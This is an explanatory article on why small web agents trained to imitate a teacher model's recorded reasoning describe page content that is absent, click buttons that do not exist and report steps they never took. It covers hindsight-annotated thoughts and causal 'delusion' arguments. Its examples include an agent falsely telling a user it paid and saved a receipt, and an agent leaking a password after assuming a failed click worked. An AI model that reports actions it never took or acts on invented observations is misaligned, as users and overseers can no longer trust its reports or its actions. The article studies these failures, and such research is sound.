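# Hallucination in web agents fine-tuned on another model's reasoning

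## What web agents are, and what counts as hallucination in them

A web agent is a language model that works on a user's task, such as booking a hotel room or comparing two prices, by reading web pages one at a time and issuing browser actions like clicks, keystrokes and scrolls. The strongest web agents run on large commercial models. Smaller ones often learn by imitation. A developer records a stronger model solving web tasks, including its written reasoning, and trains the small model to reproduce the record. Some of these small agents then describe page content that is not there, try to click buttons that do not exist, or report steps they never took. Researchers call such output hallucination, though they disagree about exactly what the term covers.

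### The loop of observation, thought and action

At each step the agent receives an observation, which is whatever information about the current page its designers chose to give it. It writes a thought, usually a few sentences on what the page contains and what to do next, and then emits one action. The browser carries out the action, the page changes, and the cycle repeats. *Fara-1.5* (Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent booking a hotel in New York. The agent has already typed the destination and opened a calendar. In its thought, it writes that the calendar is now visible and that it will click 24 November for check-in. Its action is a click at a pair of screen coordinates.

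The observation can be text, a picture or both. The usual text form is the accessibility tree, which lists the page's elements with their roles and labels ("button, Confirm Payment"). In *Scaling Web Agent Training through Automatic Data Generation and Fine-grained Evaluation* (2026), the agent gets this tree along with the task, the current address, the open browser tabs and the history of its own actions and reasoning. Fara-1.5, a family of small web agents from Microsoft, works from screenshots instead. Its only structured information about the page is the address, cut to a hundred characters, so it must identify elements by their position on the screen.

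Both forms have drawbacks. The quality of an accessibility tree depends on how well a site's owners maintain their code. *Fara-7B* (Awadallah, Lara and colleagues, 2025), a report on the predecessor of Fara-1.5, describes trees that are missing or full of hidden elements that do nothing. Screenshots avoid these problems, but a single one can take up thousands of tokens, the small units in which a language model reads and writes.

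For this reason, Fara-1.5 keeps only the three most recent screenshots in its input, but it keeps all its earlier thoughts and actions. At the tenth step, it has screenshots for three steps and only its own thoughts and actions for the other seven.

A trajectory is the full record of one attempt, with observations, thoughts and actions in order. The reasoning trace is the sequence of thoughts alone. A trajectory normally ends with an action that stops the loop and returns an answer to the user, and many users read only that answer.

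### Learning from a teacher's trajectories

In trajectory fine-tuning, a student model learns to imitate a stronger teacher model. The teacher attempts many tasks on real or simulated websites, and a verifier (a program or model that judges whether an attempt succeeded) discards the failures. The developer then splits each remaining trajectory into steps and turns each step into a training example. The input is the task and the history up to that step, and the target is the thought and action the teacher produced there.

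In symbols, with q for the task, o for an observation, r for a thought and a for an action, the student learns to raise the probability

P(rₜ, aₜ | q, o₀, r₀, a₀, …, oₜ)

for the thoughts and actions in the teacher's record. It does so one token at a time. If the teacher wrote "The calendar is now visible", training raises the probability of "The" given the history, then of "calendar" given the history and "The", and so on through to the last digit of the click coordinates. The quantity that training pushes down is

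L = −Σₖ mₖ log p(yₖ | y₁, …, yₖ₋₁),

where yₖ is the k-th token of the sequence and mₖ is 1 for tokens the student must learn to predict and 0 for the rest. The rule that sets these ones and zeros is the loss mask. In Fara-1.5 it selects the thoughts and actions of the last three turns, the ones whose screenshots are still in the input.

This formula compares the student's tokens with the teacher's tokens and does not measure whether either matches the page. The student is therefore trained to reproduce the teacher's thoughts in the same way whether they describe the screenshot accurately or mention something absent from it. Developers can try to keep false thoughts out of the training data.

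The datasets vary widely in size. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) used Google's Gemini 3 Pro as the teacher on six self-hosted sites, including a forum, a shop and a map service. Its 2,322 successful trajectories, at about seven steps each, produced 16,353 training examples. Fara-7B was trained on roughly 145,000 trajectories totaling a million steps. Fara-1.5, whose main teacher is OpenAI's GPT-5.4, draws on a collection that had reached 1.57 million steps by May 2026.

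The method works well enough to explain its popularity. On Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of 300 tasks on popular live websites, the GPT-5.4 teacher completes 83.4% of tasks, the nine-billion-parameter Fara-1.5 student completes 63.4%, and Fara-7B completes 34.1%. Another advantage, according to *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026), is that a student can learn from the visible behaviour of a closed commercial model without access to its internals.

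### Three kinds of fabrication

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example that separates the main cases. A user tells a web agent to find and click the "Submit" button on a payment form. The form has fields for the card number and security code, and two buttons, "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel". The agent writes, "I will now click the Submit button to complete the payment", and tries to click an element named submit-btn, which does not exist on the page.

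This click is a fabricated action, meaning one aimed at an element or command that does not exist in the environment. The user did supply the word "Submit", but under Liu and colleagues' rule for conflicts, the page's code takes precedence over an instruction in determining what is on the page. A sound response would have been to note that the form has no "Submit" button and either press "Confirm Payment" or ask the user.

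Suppose the click then fails and the form doesn't change, but the agent writes in its next thought that the page now shows "Payment received". This is a fabricated observation, a statement about the page that nothing in the agent's input supports. The agent then ends the task and tells the user that it has paid and saved the receipt. Its statement about the receipt is a fabricated step, a claim to have done something that does not appear in the trajectory.

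Other classifications draw finer distinctions. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, separate claims that the evidence contradicts from claims with no evidence behind them, such as a price that appears in no screenshot. They divide false claims about actions similarly. An agent's claim to have saved a receipt would be a contradiction if the payment page offered a receipt link that the agent never pressed, and a fabrication if nothing suggested that a receipt could be saved. They also list commands outside the agent's repertoire separately from real commands with wrong arguments. By that wording, a click on a missing button may well belong to the second group and not count as a "hallucinated action", so their counts may not be directly comparable with those from other studies.

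*Agent-Diff* (2026) is a benchmark for agents that operate business software through programming interfaces. Its judge checks for actions that an agent claims to have taken but that do not appear in the record. False claims that the whole task is complete are a separate category. If the task were to make a payment, falsely reporting "I saved the receipt" would be the first kind of error, and falsely reporting "the payment went through" would be the second.

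Fabricated observations can be hard to notice because they tend to be plausible. Rosset and colleagues gave human annotators a set of Fara-7B trajectories, including one for a task about UPS parcel pickup points. The answer listed services that sounded like normal UPS services, and one annotator at first gave it credit, but then rechecked the screenshots and found that none of the services appeared in them. Fara-7B is a student model trained on teacher trajectories, but this case does not show whether that training caused the fabrication.

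A fabricated action looks different depending on how the agent observes the page. An agent that reads an accessibility tree names the element it wants to click, so if it invents an element such as submit-btn, the click fails. An agent that works from screenshots gives coordinates, and the click is carried out even if the expected button doesn't exist. For example, an agent that invents a "Submit" button in its thought may click on blank space, on "Cancel", or, by luck, on "Confirm Payment". The action log then shows an ordinary click, and the invented button appears only in the thought.

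### Hallucinated, or merely wrong

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *MIRAGE-Bench*, a benchmark that tests agents at single decision points prone to invention, sort hallucinated actions by what they are unfaithful to:

- **The task instructions.** The agent breaks a stated constraint, pursues a goal the user did not set, or acts on wishes the user never expressed.
- **The interaction history.** The agent contradicts its own record, for instance by repeating a finished step or ignoring an earlier result.
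- **The observation.** The agent clicks a button that does not exist, misreads a file directory, or proceeds as if it had reached a page that it never reached.

In their scheme, hallucinated actions are a subset of wrong actions. An action can fail because the model does not know the software, planned poorly, or can no longer fit an earlier part of the history in its input. It is a hallucination when it relies on something the model made up or misperceived in its context. For example, clicking a non-existent button is a hallucination, while navigating to the wrong page is an ordinary mistake.

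Liu and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for a false belief about the state of the environment, where "belief" means what the agent's text and actions imply about the page. Planning errors and failures to follow instructions are separate faults, since both can occur when the agent has read the page correctly. On the payment form, an agent that lists both buttons accurately but presses "Confirm Payment" before entering the card number has made a planning error. If the user had asked it only to fill in the card details and leave the payment to them, an agent that read the form correctly and paid anyway would have failed to follow an instruction.

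Applied to the form, the two sets of definitions give these results:

| What the agent does | Zhang and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks a "Submit" button that does not exist | Hallucinated: unfaithful to the observation | Hallucination |
| Reports a "Payment received" message that never appeared | Hallucinated: unfaithful to the observation | Hallucination |
| Claims to have saved a receipt | Hallucinated: unfaithful to the history | Hallucination |
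| Presses "Confirm Payment" before entering the card number | Wrong, but not hallucinated | Planning error |
| Pays after the user told it not to | Hallucinated: unfaithful to the instructions | Instruction-following error |

They differ only on the last row, but that difference affects every overall rate, so a hallucination rate that includes disobedience can't be compared with one that counts only invented elements. The narrower definition is more useful for tracing inventions back to training data, because an agent that reads the page correctly but disobeys has made no false statement to trace.

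*HalluClear* (Jin, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents that operate graphical interfaces, uses a broader definition than either. It counts an action as hallucinated when the model gives it a higher probability than the best available action and its expected return is lower than the best action's by more than a set tolerance. Read literally, this definition includes bad plans, and the paper's eight error types include faulty logic and disregarded instructions as well as non-existent elements and misread attributes.

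Their definition adds a standard of comparison, the "best" action for an agent with the same information. An agent therefore does not hallucinate merely because it failed to foresee something the screen did not show. If it presses "Confirm Payment" expecting the payment to go through and the bank declines the card, this is not a hallucination, because the agent made a wrong prediction without inventing anything.

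### Why an invention does more harm in an agent

A web agent acts on what it hallucinates, whereas a chatbot only produces a false sentence that a reader may still check. Zhang and colleagues describe a case from a simulated workplace in which an agent had to message several people about their passwords. After writing to Mike Chen, it tried to open the conversation with Mark Johnson, but its click command was malformed, and the observation clearly showed that the screen was still on Mike's conversation. The agent proceeded as though the switch had worked and sent Mark's password to Mike. The malformed command was harmless by itself, and the leak came from the agent's false belief that it had worked.

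The invented claim also stays in the agent's history. On the payment form, the sentence "Payment received" becomes part of the input to every later step. In an agent built like Fara-1.5, the screenshot that refutes it is dropped from the input three steps later, but the sentence remains. An agent writing its final answer after that would have a written statement that the payment succeeded and no screenshot to contradict it. This is an inference from the design, not a measured effect. The survey *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning and colleagues, 2025) likewise argues, without measurements, that errors in agents spread through longer chains and do more damage than errors in single answers.

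There is some experimental evidence that models rely on their own action history. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general-purpose model with no special training on web trajectories, on live websites and gave it a list of the available actions at every step. They then took steps where the model had chosen correctly and added random noise to its internal representation of that list. The model's choice changed when the list was the only source for the right element. In about half of the steps, the model had used the same element before, and it recovered the name from its action history. These names were correct, so the experiment does not show that a model would reuse an invented name, but it does show that an earlier entry can influence an action when the current page gives no usable guidance.

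In the same study, 32.6% of the 2,071 actions the model took over 300 episodes were not on the list of available actions. Most often these were aimed at elements like "Search", "Explore" or "Find" that the page did not have. For example, when asked to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on the car dealer CarMax's site, the model tried to type into a search box that was not among its options, when it could have clicked a link labelled "Shop". This model had never been trained to imitate a teacher's web reasoning, so a high rate of fabricated actions in a student model is weak evidence that its training caused them, unless someone has also measured the same model before that training.

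## How teacher reasoning is produced, and where false statements enter

Either the teacher writes the thoughts in a student's training data while it works on the task, or an annotator, usually another language model, adds them later to a finished record of actions. The annotator often has information that an agent lacks when it acts, such as which button the agent went on to press or what the next page contained. When that information gets into a thought, the student learns to write statements that its own input does not support.

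Let q be the task, as before, and hₜ the history up to and including the current page. The methods in use differ in what the writer of the thought rₜ receives:

- live recording: q and hₜ
- hindsight annotation: q, hₜ and the action aₜ
- hindsight annotation with the result: q, hₜ, aₜ and the next page oₜ₊₁
- hindsight annotation with the whole future: q, hₜ, aₜ, oₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁ and everything after that

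The student always has to produce rₜ from q and hₜ alone.

### Thoughts recorded while the teacher works

With live recording, the teacher has no information that the student lacks, as long as both get the same view of the page. But the teacher can still misread the page, and common filters don't catch these errors.

In the payment form example, a teacher that works from screenshots might write "I will press Submit" and then click the coordinates of "Confirm Payment". The payment goes through and the verifier records a success. The student then trains on a thought about a button the form does not have.

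*WebSailor* (Li, Zhang and Yin, 2025), a project that trains agents to find obscure facts on the web, keeps a teacher's trajectory if its final answer is correct, it fits into 32,000 tokens and it contains more than five tool calls. None of these conditions tests whether the teacher's thoughts describe the pages accurately.

People can check the thoughts directly. For *Mobile-R1* (2025), a project on phone agents, human annotators read a model's recorded thinking and rewrote any errors and redundancies they found. Each corrected thought gives the current screen, the next action and its purpose, for example that the agent is on the phone's home screen and should click the Taobao app to open Taobao. Anyone with the screenshot can quickly verify the description of the screen. Checking every thought would take a lot of labour for a dataset like Fara-7B's, which has a million steps.

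### Thoughts written for a known action

Many recordings of people using websites list the clicks and keystrokes but not the reasons for them, so a developer who wants a student model that reasons must get the reasons from somewhere else.

*ReAct Meets ActRe* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method for producing teacher reasoning that later projects adopted. Its agent shopped on WebShop, a simulated online store. When the agent failed a training task, the system composed twenty new attempts, replacing the agent's choice at some steps with a randomly sampled action. A prompted GPT-3.5, called ActRe, received the history and the sampled action and wrote a reason for the action. The system placed this reason before the action, as if the agent had thought first, and continued the attempt. It kept only the composed attempts that completed the task.

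Training brought a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model to a 49% success rate on a single try, close to the average person's 50% but below expert shoppers' 59.6%. The rate was 54.8% when a task counted as solved if any of the agents from four rounds of training solved it.

Randomly sampled actions are chosen by a random draw, so ActRe made up every reason for them afterwards. Such a reason can still describe the page accurately, as in "This shirt is blue and under $30". False statements can enter when nothing on the page justifies the action. For example, if the sampled action on the payment form is "Cancel", an annotator that must justify it might write that the total exceeds the user's budget, although the form shows no total. The success filter would probably remove this attempt, because the payment never happens. But it would keep an attempt in which the agent took a pointless detour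 but still completed the task, along with any reason the annotator made up for the detour.

Qin, Ye and colleagues (2025) used the same approach on a much larger scale for UI-TARS, a family of ByteDance agents that operate computers and phones from screenshots. The training data included about 145,000 open-source phone trajectories and 6,400 web trajectories, recorded as observations and actions without thoughts. A vision-language model wrote the missing thoughts one step at a time, given the instruction, the earlier steps, the current screenshot and the recorded action. The earlier steps included the thoughts it had already written, so a detail invented at step three would be part of its input at step four.

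Qin and colleagues themselves saw a flaw in this. They argue that an annotator who knows the action may write a thought that fits it only on the surface and leaves out the reasoning that would lead to it.

### Why a matching action is weak evidence

Their remedy, which they call thought bootstrapping, is to hide the answer. An early version of UI-TARS receives the instruction, the history and the current screenshot, but not the recorded action. It produces several pairs of a thought and an action, and the developers keep a pair whose action equals the one on record:

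(r̂ᵢ, âᵢ) ~ P(r, a | q, hₜ), keep r̂ᵢ if âᵢ = aₜ

Qin and colleagues argue that this forces the model to make a real decision instead of defending one already made. It does remove one source of false statements, since a model that doesn't know the action cannot invent a page detail to justify it. But the method is still live recording with a filter on the action, and it has the same weakness as live recording. A sample that reads "I will press Submit" and clicks "Confirm Payment" passes because the click is correct.

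A match also means less the more often the model tries. Suppose its thoughts don't help and it picks at random among the form's two fields and two buttons. One sample matches the record a quarter of the time. With eight samples, the chance of at least one match is 1 − (3/4)⁸, or about 90%. Real models do better than chance, so this overstates the problem, but a match after many failures is still weak evidence that the thought that came with it is sound.

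Comparing two actions requires some tolerance, because two clicks on the same button rarely land on the same pixel. *Learning with Challenges* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scores a phone agent's click as correct if it lands inside the target element or within 14% of the screen's diagonal from the reference point. On a phone screen of 1,080 by 2,400 pixels, that is about 370 pixels, a third of the screen's width. Typed text passes if it is at least half similar to the reference. Kang and colleagues did not use this rule to select thoughts, but a rule this loose could accept a thought about one button paired with a click meant for its neighbour.

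Finished agents sometimes act correctly after a thought that implies a different action. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Say One Thing, Do Another?*, measured this in three families of phone agents, including UI-TARS. At each step they compared the reference action with the action the agent took and the action its thought implied. A separate model worked out the implied action from the thought, the screen and the history. They use "execution gap" for a correct thought followed by a wrong action, and "reasoning gap" for a correct action after a thought that implies a different one.

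Execution gaps were more common in 14 of 18 combinations of model and dataset. On one dataset, AITZ, UI-TARS and another agent, AgentCPM-GUI, showed the opposite pattern, and their actions were right more often than their thoughts. Dong and colleagues attribute this to shortcuts learned in fine-tuning, where the agent goes straight from screen to action and makes little use of the thought it has written. A filter that checks only the action would keep every step with a correct action and a wrong thought.

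Even their test would miss many fabricated observations. The model that interprets the thought also sees the screen, so it could read "press Submit", find "Confirm Payment" as the only sensible target, and mark the thought as correct. The study checked whether thoughts matched actions, but not whether they described the screens truthfully.

### Thoughts written with the next page in view

Li and colleagues discarded the reasoning their teacher models wrote while working on the tasks. The teachers were open reasoning models such as QwQ-32B, which write at great length. Li and colleagues were concerned that training on this text's strong style might keep the student from developing its own strategies, and that over dozens of tool calls the accumulated reasoning could exceed the student's context, the amount of text it can take in at once.

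They therefore kept the teacher's actions and observations and had a separate model write a short new thought for every step. This model does not shorten the original thought, because it never receives it. In the notation used here, it samples

r̂ₜ ~ A(r | hₜ, aₜ, oₜ₊₁),

where A is the annotator and the thoughts inside hₜ are the new ones. The last term is the result of the action. The annotator has already read what the search returned when it writes the thought that is supposed to come before the search.

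One of the training questions asks for a scientific chronology whose final year is also the year in which a fifth-century hymn writer died. In a hypothetical case, the teacher first searches for the writer, and the results give the year as 450. The annotator could write, as the thought before that search, "The writer died in 450, so I should confirm this and look for chronologies that end there." A student that learns this pattern would state a date before looking anything up. A careful annotator would avoid this mistake, but none of the three filters would remove it.

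In WebSailor, false statements may also enter through page summaries. When the agent visits a page, a language model, Qwen-2.5-72B, reads it and returns a summary instead of the page itself. If the summary contains an error and the student repeats it, the student's statement matches its observation but is wrong about the page.

The finished agents did well for their size. On BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find, the seven-billion-parameter WebSailor answered 6.7% of the English questions correctly, while WebDancer, an earlier agent with 32 billion parameters, answered 2.5%. The comparison combines the effects of harder training questions, rewritten thoughts and reinforcement learning, so it cannot show how much the rewriting contributed.

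The phone pipeline of Kang and colleagues shows the timing problem more clearly. One agent explores Android apps without any user task. Afterwards, a second model receives each action with screenshots from before and after it, and is instructed to write a short thought that a good agent could have had "BEFORE taking this action". The thought should refer to visible evidence where possible, but the instruction does not restrict that evidence to the first screenshot, so the model can cite a message from the second screenshot and still follow the instruction.

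A model writes the user's task last, from the completed sequence of actions and thoughts, so the thoughts explain how each action serves a goal that did not exist when the agent acted. Kang and colleagues prevent one problem this could cause by requiring the task to contain, word for word, any text the agent typed. Without this rule, the student would have to learn to type a name or an address that did not appear in its input.

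After fine-tuning on 500 such trajectories, Qwen3-VL-8B, a general-purpose model, completed 45.7% of tasks on the AndroidWorld benchmark, up from 31.0%. AndroidWorld tests phone agents rather than web agents, and the score measures whether tasks are completed, not whether the thoughts are true.

### Thoughts rebuilt from the whole trajectory

Hu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *WEBCOT*, went furthest in showing the annotator what happened later in a trajectory, and they worked with web agents. They wanted to train Llama-3.3-70B, which received pages as accessibility trees, to plan ahead, compare options and back out of mistakes. They reconstructed the thoughts differently for each skill.

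To teach planning, Hu and colleagues looked for trajectories with loops, where the agent returned to an earlier page. They cut the steps in between and had GPT-4o-mini replace the thoughts in the remaining steps. For each step, the model received the task, the history, the current page, the original thought, the chosen action and the rest of the trajectory. They told it to write "supposing that the given current action has not been taken" and to describe what would happen next. They also advised it not to mention the action at the start of the thought. The new thoughts therefore present as predictions what the model copied from later steps in the trajectory.

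To teach the student to compare options, Hu and colleagues started from a method called WebDreamer. At each step, WebDreamer proposes several actions, has GPT-4o predict the next two pages for each, scores the predicted outcomes and carries out the best action. They turned this procedure into a single written thought that lists each possible action with a "Simulated Output" and a score. The student learns to do in one pass what WebDreamer does in many model calls, generating an average of 422 tokens per task instead of 2,666. It also learns to describe pages that the browser has not loaded. The "Simulated Output" label marks these descriptions as predictions, which makes them safer than plain statements about the page.

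To teach recovery, the researchers took a successful trajectory, tried a different action at one step in a real browser, and checked whether the new path failed. If it did, they added a step in which the agent goes back, with a thought explaining why. The annotator wrote that explanation after being told that the action would not lead to success. If the page gives no sign of this, the annotator has to come up with a reason. The published formula for these trajectories also pairs the wrong action with the original thought, which argued for the right one. This may be a notation error, but if the formula is accurate, the student trains on steps where thought and action disagree.

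What the writer knows affects what can end up in a thought. In the constructed payment form example, the agent has filled in the card details and is about to press "Confirm Payment". The next page will show a receipt, and a later one will show the delivery date.

| What the writer has | A thought it might write before the click | Support in the student's input |
|---|---|---|
| The task, the history and the form | "Both card fields are filled in, so I will press 'Confirm Payment'." | Full |
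| Also the action | "I have double-checked the card number, so I will press 'Confirm Payment'." | None for the check, which is a fabricated step |
| Also the next page | "The card is valid, so I will press 'Confirm Payment' to get receipt 4471." | None for the card's validity or the receipt number |
| Also the rest of the trajectory | "I will confirm the payment and then report delivery on 3 December." | None for the date |

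All of these thoughts lead to the correct click, and everything in the last two is true of the trajectory as a whole. A verifier with access to all the screenshots could therefore approve them. Finding the fault requires comparing each thought with what the agent had seen by that step.

A prediction worded as a prediction, such as "This should produce a receipt," would be harmless at first, because it follows from how shops usually work and the next page will confirm or refute it. But UI-TARS, Fara-1.5 and the agent of Hu and colleagues keep thoughts in the input longer than pages. Once the page that refuted a prediction is no longer in the input, a student might mistake the prediction for a record of something that happened. No experiment in these studies tests this.

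### What the rebuilt thoughts gained, and what went wrong

Hu and colleagues tested their student models on three benchmarks. WebVoyager and Mind2Web-Live contain tasks on live websites, and SimpleQA contains short factual questions that the agent answers by searching the web. The table gives success rates in percent for Llama-3.3-70B after different kinds of training.

| Training data | WebVoyager | Mind2Web-Live | SimpleQA |
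|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.68 | 5.7 | 25.0 |
| Its own successful trajectories | 29.50 | 7.5 | 33.0 |
| Successful trajectories of QwQ-32B | 30.65 | 18.9 | 52.0 |
| Own trajectories, planning thoughts only where there was a loop | 31.77 | 17.0 | 49.0 |
| Own trajectories, planning thoughts everywhere | 19.22 | 9.4 | 49.0 |
| Full mixture with planning, comparison and recovery | 41.04 | 20.8 | 56.0 |

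On WebVoyager, the agent trained on the full mixture scored more than ten points higher than the one trained on live thoughts from a reasoning model. It also beat GPT-4o, which scored 34.54. Generating the rebuilt thoughts with GPT-4o-mini cost less than $28.

The trajectories changed along with the thoughts, so Hu and colleagues also trained students on the new trajectories with the original thoughts. For the planning data, this made almost no difference on WebVoyager (31.43 against 31.77), so nearly all of that gain came from the trajectories. With the comparison data added, the rebuilt thoughts helped more on WebVoyager (34.38 against 28.01) and SimpleQA (52 against 48), but did worse on Mind2Web-Live (15.1 against 20.8). The published scores on Mind2Web-Live are all consistent with a test of only 53 tasks, which would make the difference three tasks.

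The fifth row of the table is the closest thing to evidence of harm. When the annotator rewrote every thought with later steps in view, not just those in trajectories with loops, WebVoyager success fell by more than twelve points, to below that of the untrained model. Hu and colleagues write that hallucination was "frequently observed" in the student trained on these thoughts, and they give two examples.

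In the first case, the task was to compare the price and screen size of two iPhone models. The agent was on Apple's general iPhone page, whose accessibility tree contained links to several models but no prices. It wrote that it was on the page for the iPhone 16 Pro and that the page listed a starting price of $799 for the 128GB version. It then stopped and gave this price as its answer. In the second case, the agent was on the homepage of Wolfram Alpha, a site that answers calculation questions. It wrote that the query was already in the input field and tried to click a compute button with the number 11. The tree had five elements, none of them an input field or a compute button. The agent fabricated observations in both cases, and in the second it also fabricated an action.

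Hu and colleagues had asked the annotator how necessary "the current action" was for completing the task and what would follow it. Both of the student's thoughts read like answers to those questions, although the student has neither the recorded action nor the future that the questions assumed. The thought on the Apple page describes "the current action" of stopping as "both necessary and sufficient", as though the student had already been given the action. The thought on Wolfram Alpha explains what the results page will contain and why the click is crucial.

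This makes it plausible, but does not establish, that training on thoughts written with the whole future in view causes hallucination. Hu and colleagues did not count hallucinations in any student or in the untrained Llama, so the size of any increase is unknown. The better-performing student also trained on thoughts written with the future in view, but on fewer of them. Rewriting all the thoughts changed their style and length as well as their content, which could have lowered success by itself. A cleaner test would have the same annotator rewrite the same steps twice, once with the future in view and once without, then count the unsupported statements made by a student trained on each version.

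The argument that the other leaks introduce false statements rests on reasoning alone. Yang and colleagues, Li and colleagues and Kang and colleagues report that success rates rose for students trained on thoughts whose writers knew the action or its result, but fabrication could have risen, fallen or stayed the same. This is also true of WebCoT's simulated pages, which came with higher success on WebVoyager but no count of false statements.

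Success rates can hide fabrication, depending on the judge. GPT-4o scored the WebCoT tests under instructions to "choose to believe the content" when an agent's answer contained something that did not appear on the final page. Under that rule, an agent could invent a price that was not on the page and still be marked correct.

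## Why a student invents what its teacher could see

A student can learn to write false thoughts from a teacher whose thoughts are all true. This can happen when the teacher's thoughts depend on something the student doesn't get, such as the next page, or a badge that appears in a screenshot but not in the accessibility tree. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) gives a general argument for why this happens to any model that learns to predict an expert's actions and must then choose actions itself. For a web agent, the argument implies two errors. The student guesses what the teacher could see, and then treats its own guess as evidence that the guess was right.

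### Predicting an expert and replacing one

Ortega and colleagues start with a game with two boxes. One box holds a prize and the other a frog, and each arrangement is equally likely. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model trains on records of many games, which include the box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew beforehand.

The model can't tell in advance which box the expert will open. But as long as it only watches, it can infer from the expert's opening box 1 that the prize is there, so it predicts a prize and is right every time.

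When the model has to play, it picks a box at random, because each box was the right one in half of the records. Suppose it opens box 1. If it applies the rule it learned from the records, it again predicts a prize with certainty, although the true chance is one half.

With θ for the location of the prize and a for the opened box, the model has learned that

P(θ = a | a) = 1.

This is correct when the expert chose the box. For a player who chose blindly, the correct probability is

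P(θ = a | do(a)) = P(θ = a) = 1/2.

The do-operator comes from the mathematics of causation. The first formula conditions on the action, which means using it as a clue to whatever caused it. The second intervenes on the action, which means setting it independently of its usual causes, so that it carries no information about them. A player can still learn from the action's effects. For example, the player learns where the prize is from finding a frog in box 1, but not from having picked box 1.

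The same mistake can build up over many steps. Ortega and colleagues simulated five slot machines, one that pays out 75% of the time and four that pay out 25%. The expert knows which machine is best and plays it in 60% of rounds and each of the others in 10%. The model imitates this expert without knowing which machine is best. When it treated its own past choices as if the expert had made them, it settled on a wrong machine in two of three runs. In one of those, it played machine 3 in nineteen of twenty rounds and won only five times. When it treated its choices as interventions, it tried more machines at first and was playing mostly the best one by the end of all three runs.

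Three runs are a small sample, but the arithmetic shows why losing didn't correct the model. Suppose machine 1 is the best and the model has just played machine 3 and lost. The expert would be six times as likely to play machine 3 if machine 3 were the best than if machine 1 were (0.6 against 0.1). A loss on machine 3 is three times as likely if machine 1 is the best (0.75 against 0.25). A model that counts its own choice as evidence therefore doubles the odds in favour of machine 3 over machine 1 after each such loss (6/3 = 2), when it should cut them to a third.

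### A stock label the student cannot see

A thought is text that the agent produces, so it counts as an action in this argument. For example, an online shop might mark each item with a coloured stock label. The teacher sees the label in screenshots, but the student reads an accessibility tree that omits it. The shop has 70% of its items in stock, and nothing else on the page shows which ones. The teacher always reports an item's stock status correctly in its thoughts.

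The student's training data then contains pages that look the same to it, 70% of them followed by "in stock" and 30% by "out of stock". If the student gives "in stock" the probability p, its average loss on this statement is

−0.7 log p − 0.3 log(1 − p),

which is lowest at p = 0.7. A perfectly trained student that samples its text therefore writes "in stock" 70% of the time, whatever the truth. It is wrong when it writes "in stock" about a missing item or "out of stock" about an available one:

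0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42.

So 42% of the student's statements are false. A student that always outputs its most likely text would always write "in stock" and be wrong in only 30% of cases. It would be accurate to write that the page doesn't show whether the item is in stock. But the teacher never had a reason to write this, so the student has no example of it, and training makes the student less likely to write it.

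The second error comes at the next step. In the training data the written statement was always true, so everything the teacher did after writing "in stock" suited an item that was in stock. The student learns to continue in the same way, as if

P(in stock | "in stock") = 1,

when the correct value for a statement it made up is 0.7. After writing "out of stock" it proceeds as if the chance of finding the item were zero, although that chance is also 0.7. In neither case does it learn to go back and check, because the teacher never needed to.

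If a task involves five such items, each with its own label, the chance that all five statements are true is 0.58⁵, or less than 7%, so the chance of at least one false statement is about 93%. For a student that always writes "in stock", that chance is 83%.

Real teachers make mistakes, so a student should learn to be less than completely certain of statements like its teacher's. This may not help much. Suppose an item has a 70% chance of being in stock, and the teacher's statements about stock are right 99% of the time. The student writes "in stock", and the next page shows a greyed-out order button, which is twenty times as likely if the item is out of stock. Based only on the button, the chance that the item is available drops to about 10%. If the student also counts its own sentence as though the teacher had written it, the chance rises to 92%, and the student would continue with the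 order despite what the page shows.

Ortega and colleagues point out that a larger model or more data of the same kind would not remove these errors. The student in the example already fits its training data as well as possible.

### Measuring the delusion

Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, turned the idea into a quantity. For a hidden state s, they define delusion as

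λ(p) = D_KL( p(a | s) ‖ p(a) ).

D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are the same. Here it compares the behaviour of an expert who sees s with that behaviour averaged over s. For an item in stock, the teacher writes "in stock" with probability 1 and the student with probability 0.7, so the divergence is ln(1/0.7), or 0.36. For an item out of stock, the student matches the teacher with probability 0.3, so the divergence is ln(1/0.3), or 1.20. The average over all items is 0.61. If the teacher's thoughts never mentioned stock, the delusion would be zero. The quantity therefore measures how strongly the teacher's behaviour depends on hidden information, not how often the student is wrong.

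Douglas and colleagues also describe how this might look in a language model. Someone asks the model who wrote a research paper, and the model, unsure, picks the name Maxwell. That name is now part of its input, in text that reads like a statement of fact, and the model continues as if Maxwell were the author.

Their experiment used a much simpler setting, a padlock with fifteen switches that opens when all of them match a secret code. The first ten digits of the code are the same in every game, and the last five change. A small model trained on games by experts who knew the whole code and so never needed a second try. The model could learn the ten fixed digits from these games, but not the five that changed.

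Douglas and colleagues describe a smaller version with three changing digits. After flipping the last three switches one by one, a model trained on expert games predicts with nearly 100% confidence that the lock will now be open, even though it has tried only four of the eight possible combinations.

They then trained the model further on games it had played itself, marking each game it failed to solve as a failure. The delusion measure fell from 1.3863 to 0.1773. A model that is certain of an outcome whose true chance is one in four would score about 1.39. The model lost most of its false confidence, but the rate at which it found the code rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%.

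The experiment does not measure λ itself, because it compares the model's predictions about the lock with the true odds, whereas the formal definition compares two policies. The model was also only a three-layer network trained solely on this game. Douglas and colleagues name full-scale language models as the next step.

### When the argument fails

The argument applies only to facts that the student cannot work out from its input. If the accessibility tree contains the words "Out of stock", the student can read them, so its own statement that the item is out of stock adds no information. Conditioning on that statement then gives the same probability as intervening on it. Ortega and colleagues expect the problem to be negligible wherever observations are this informative.

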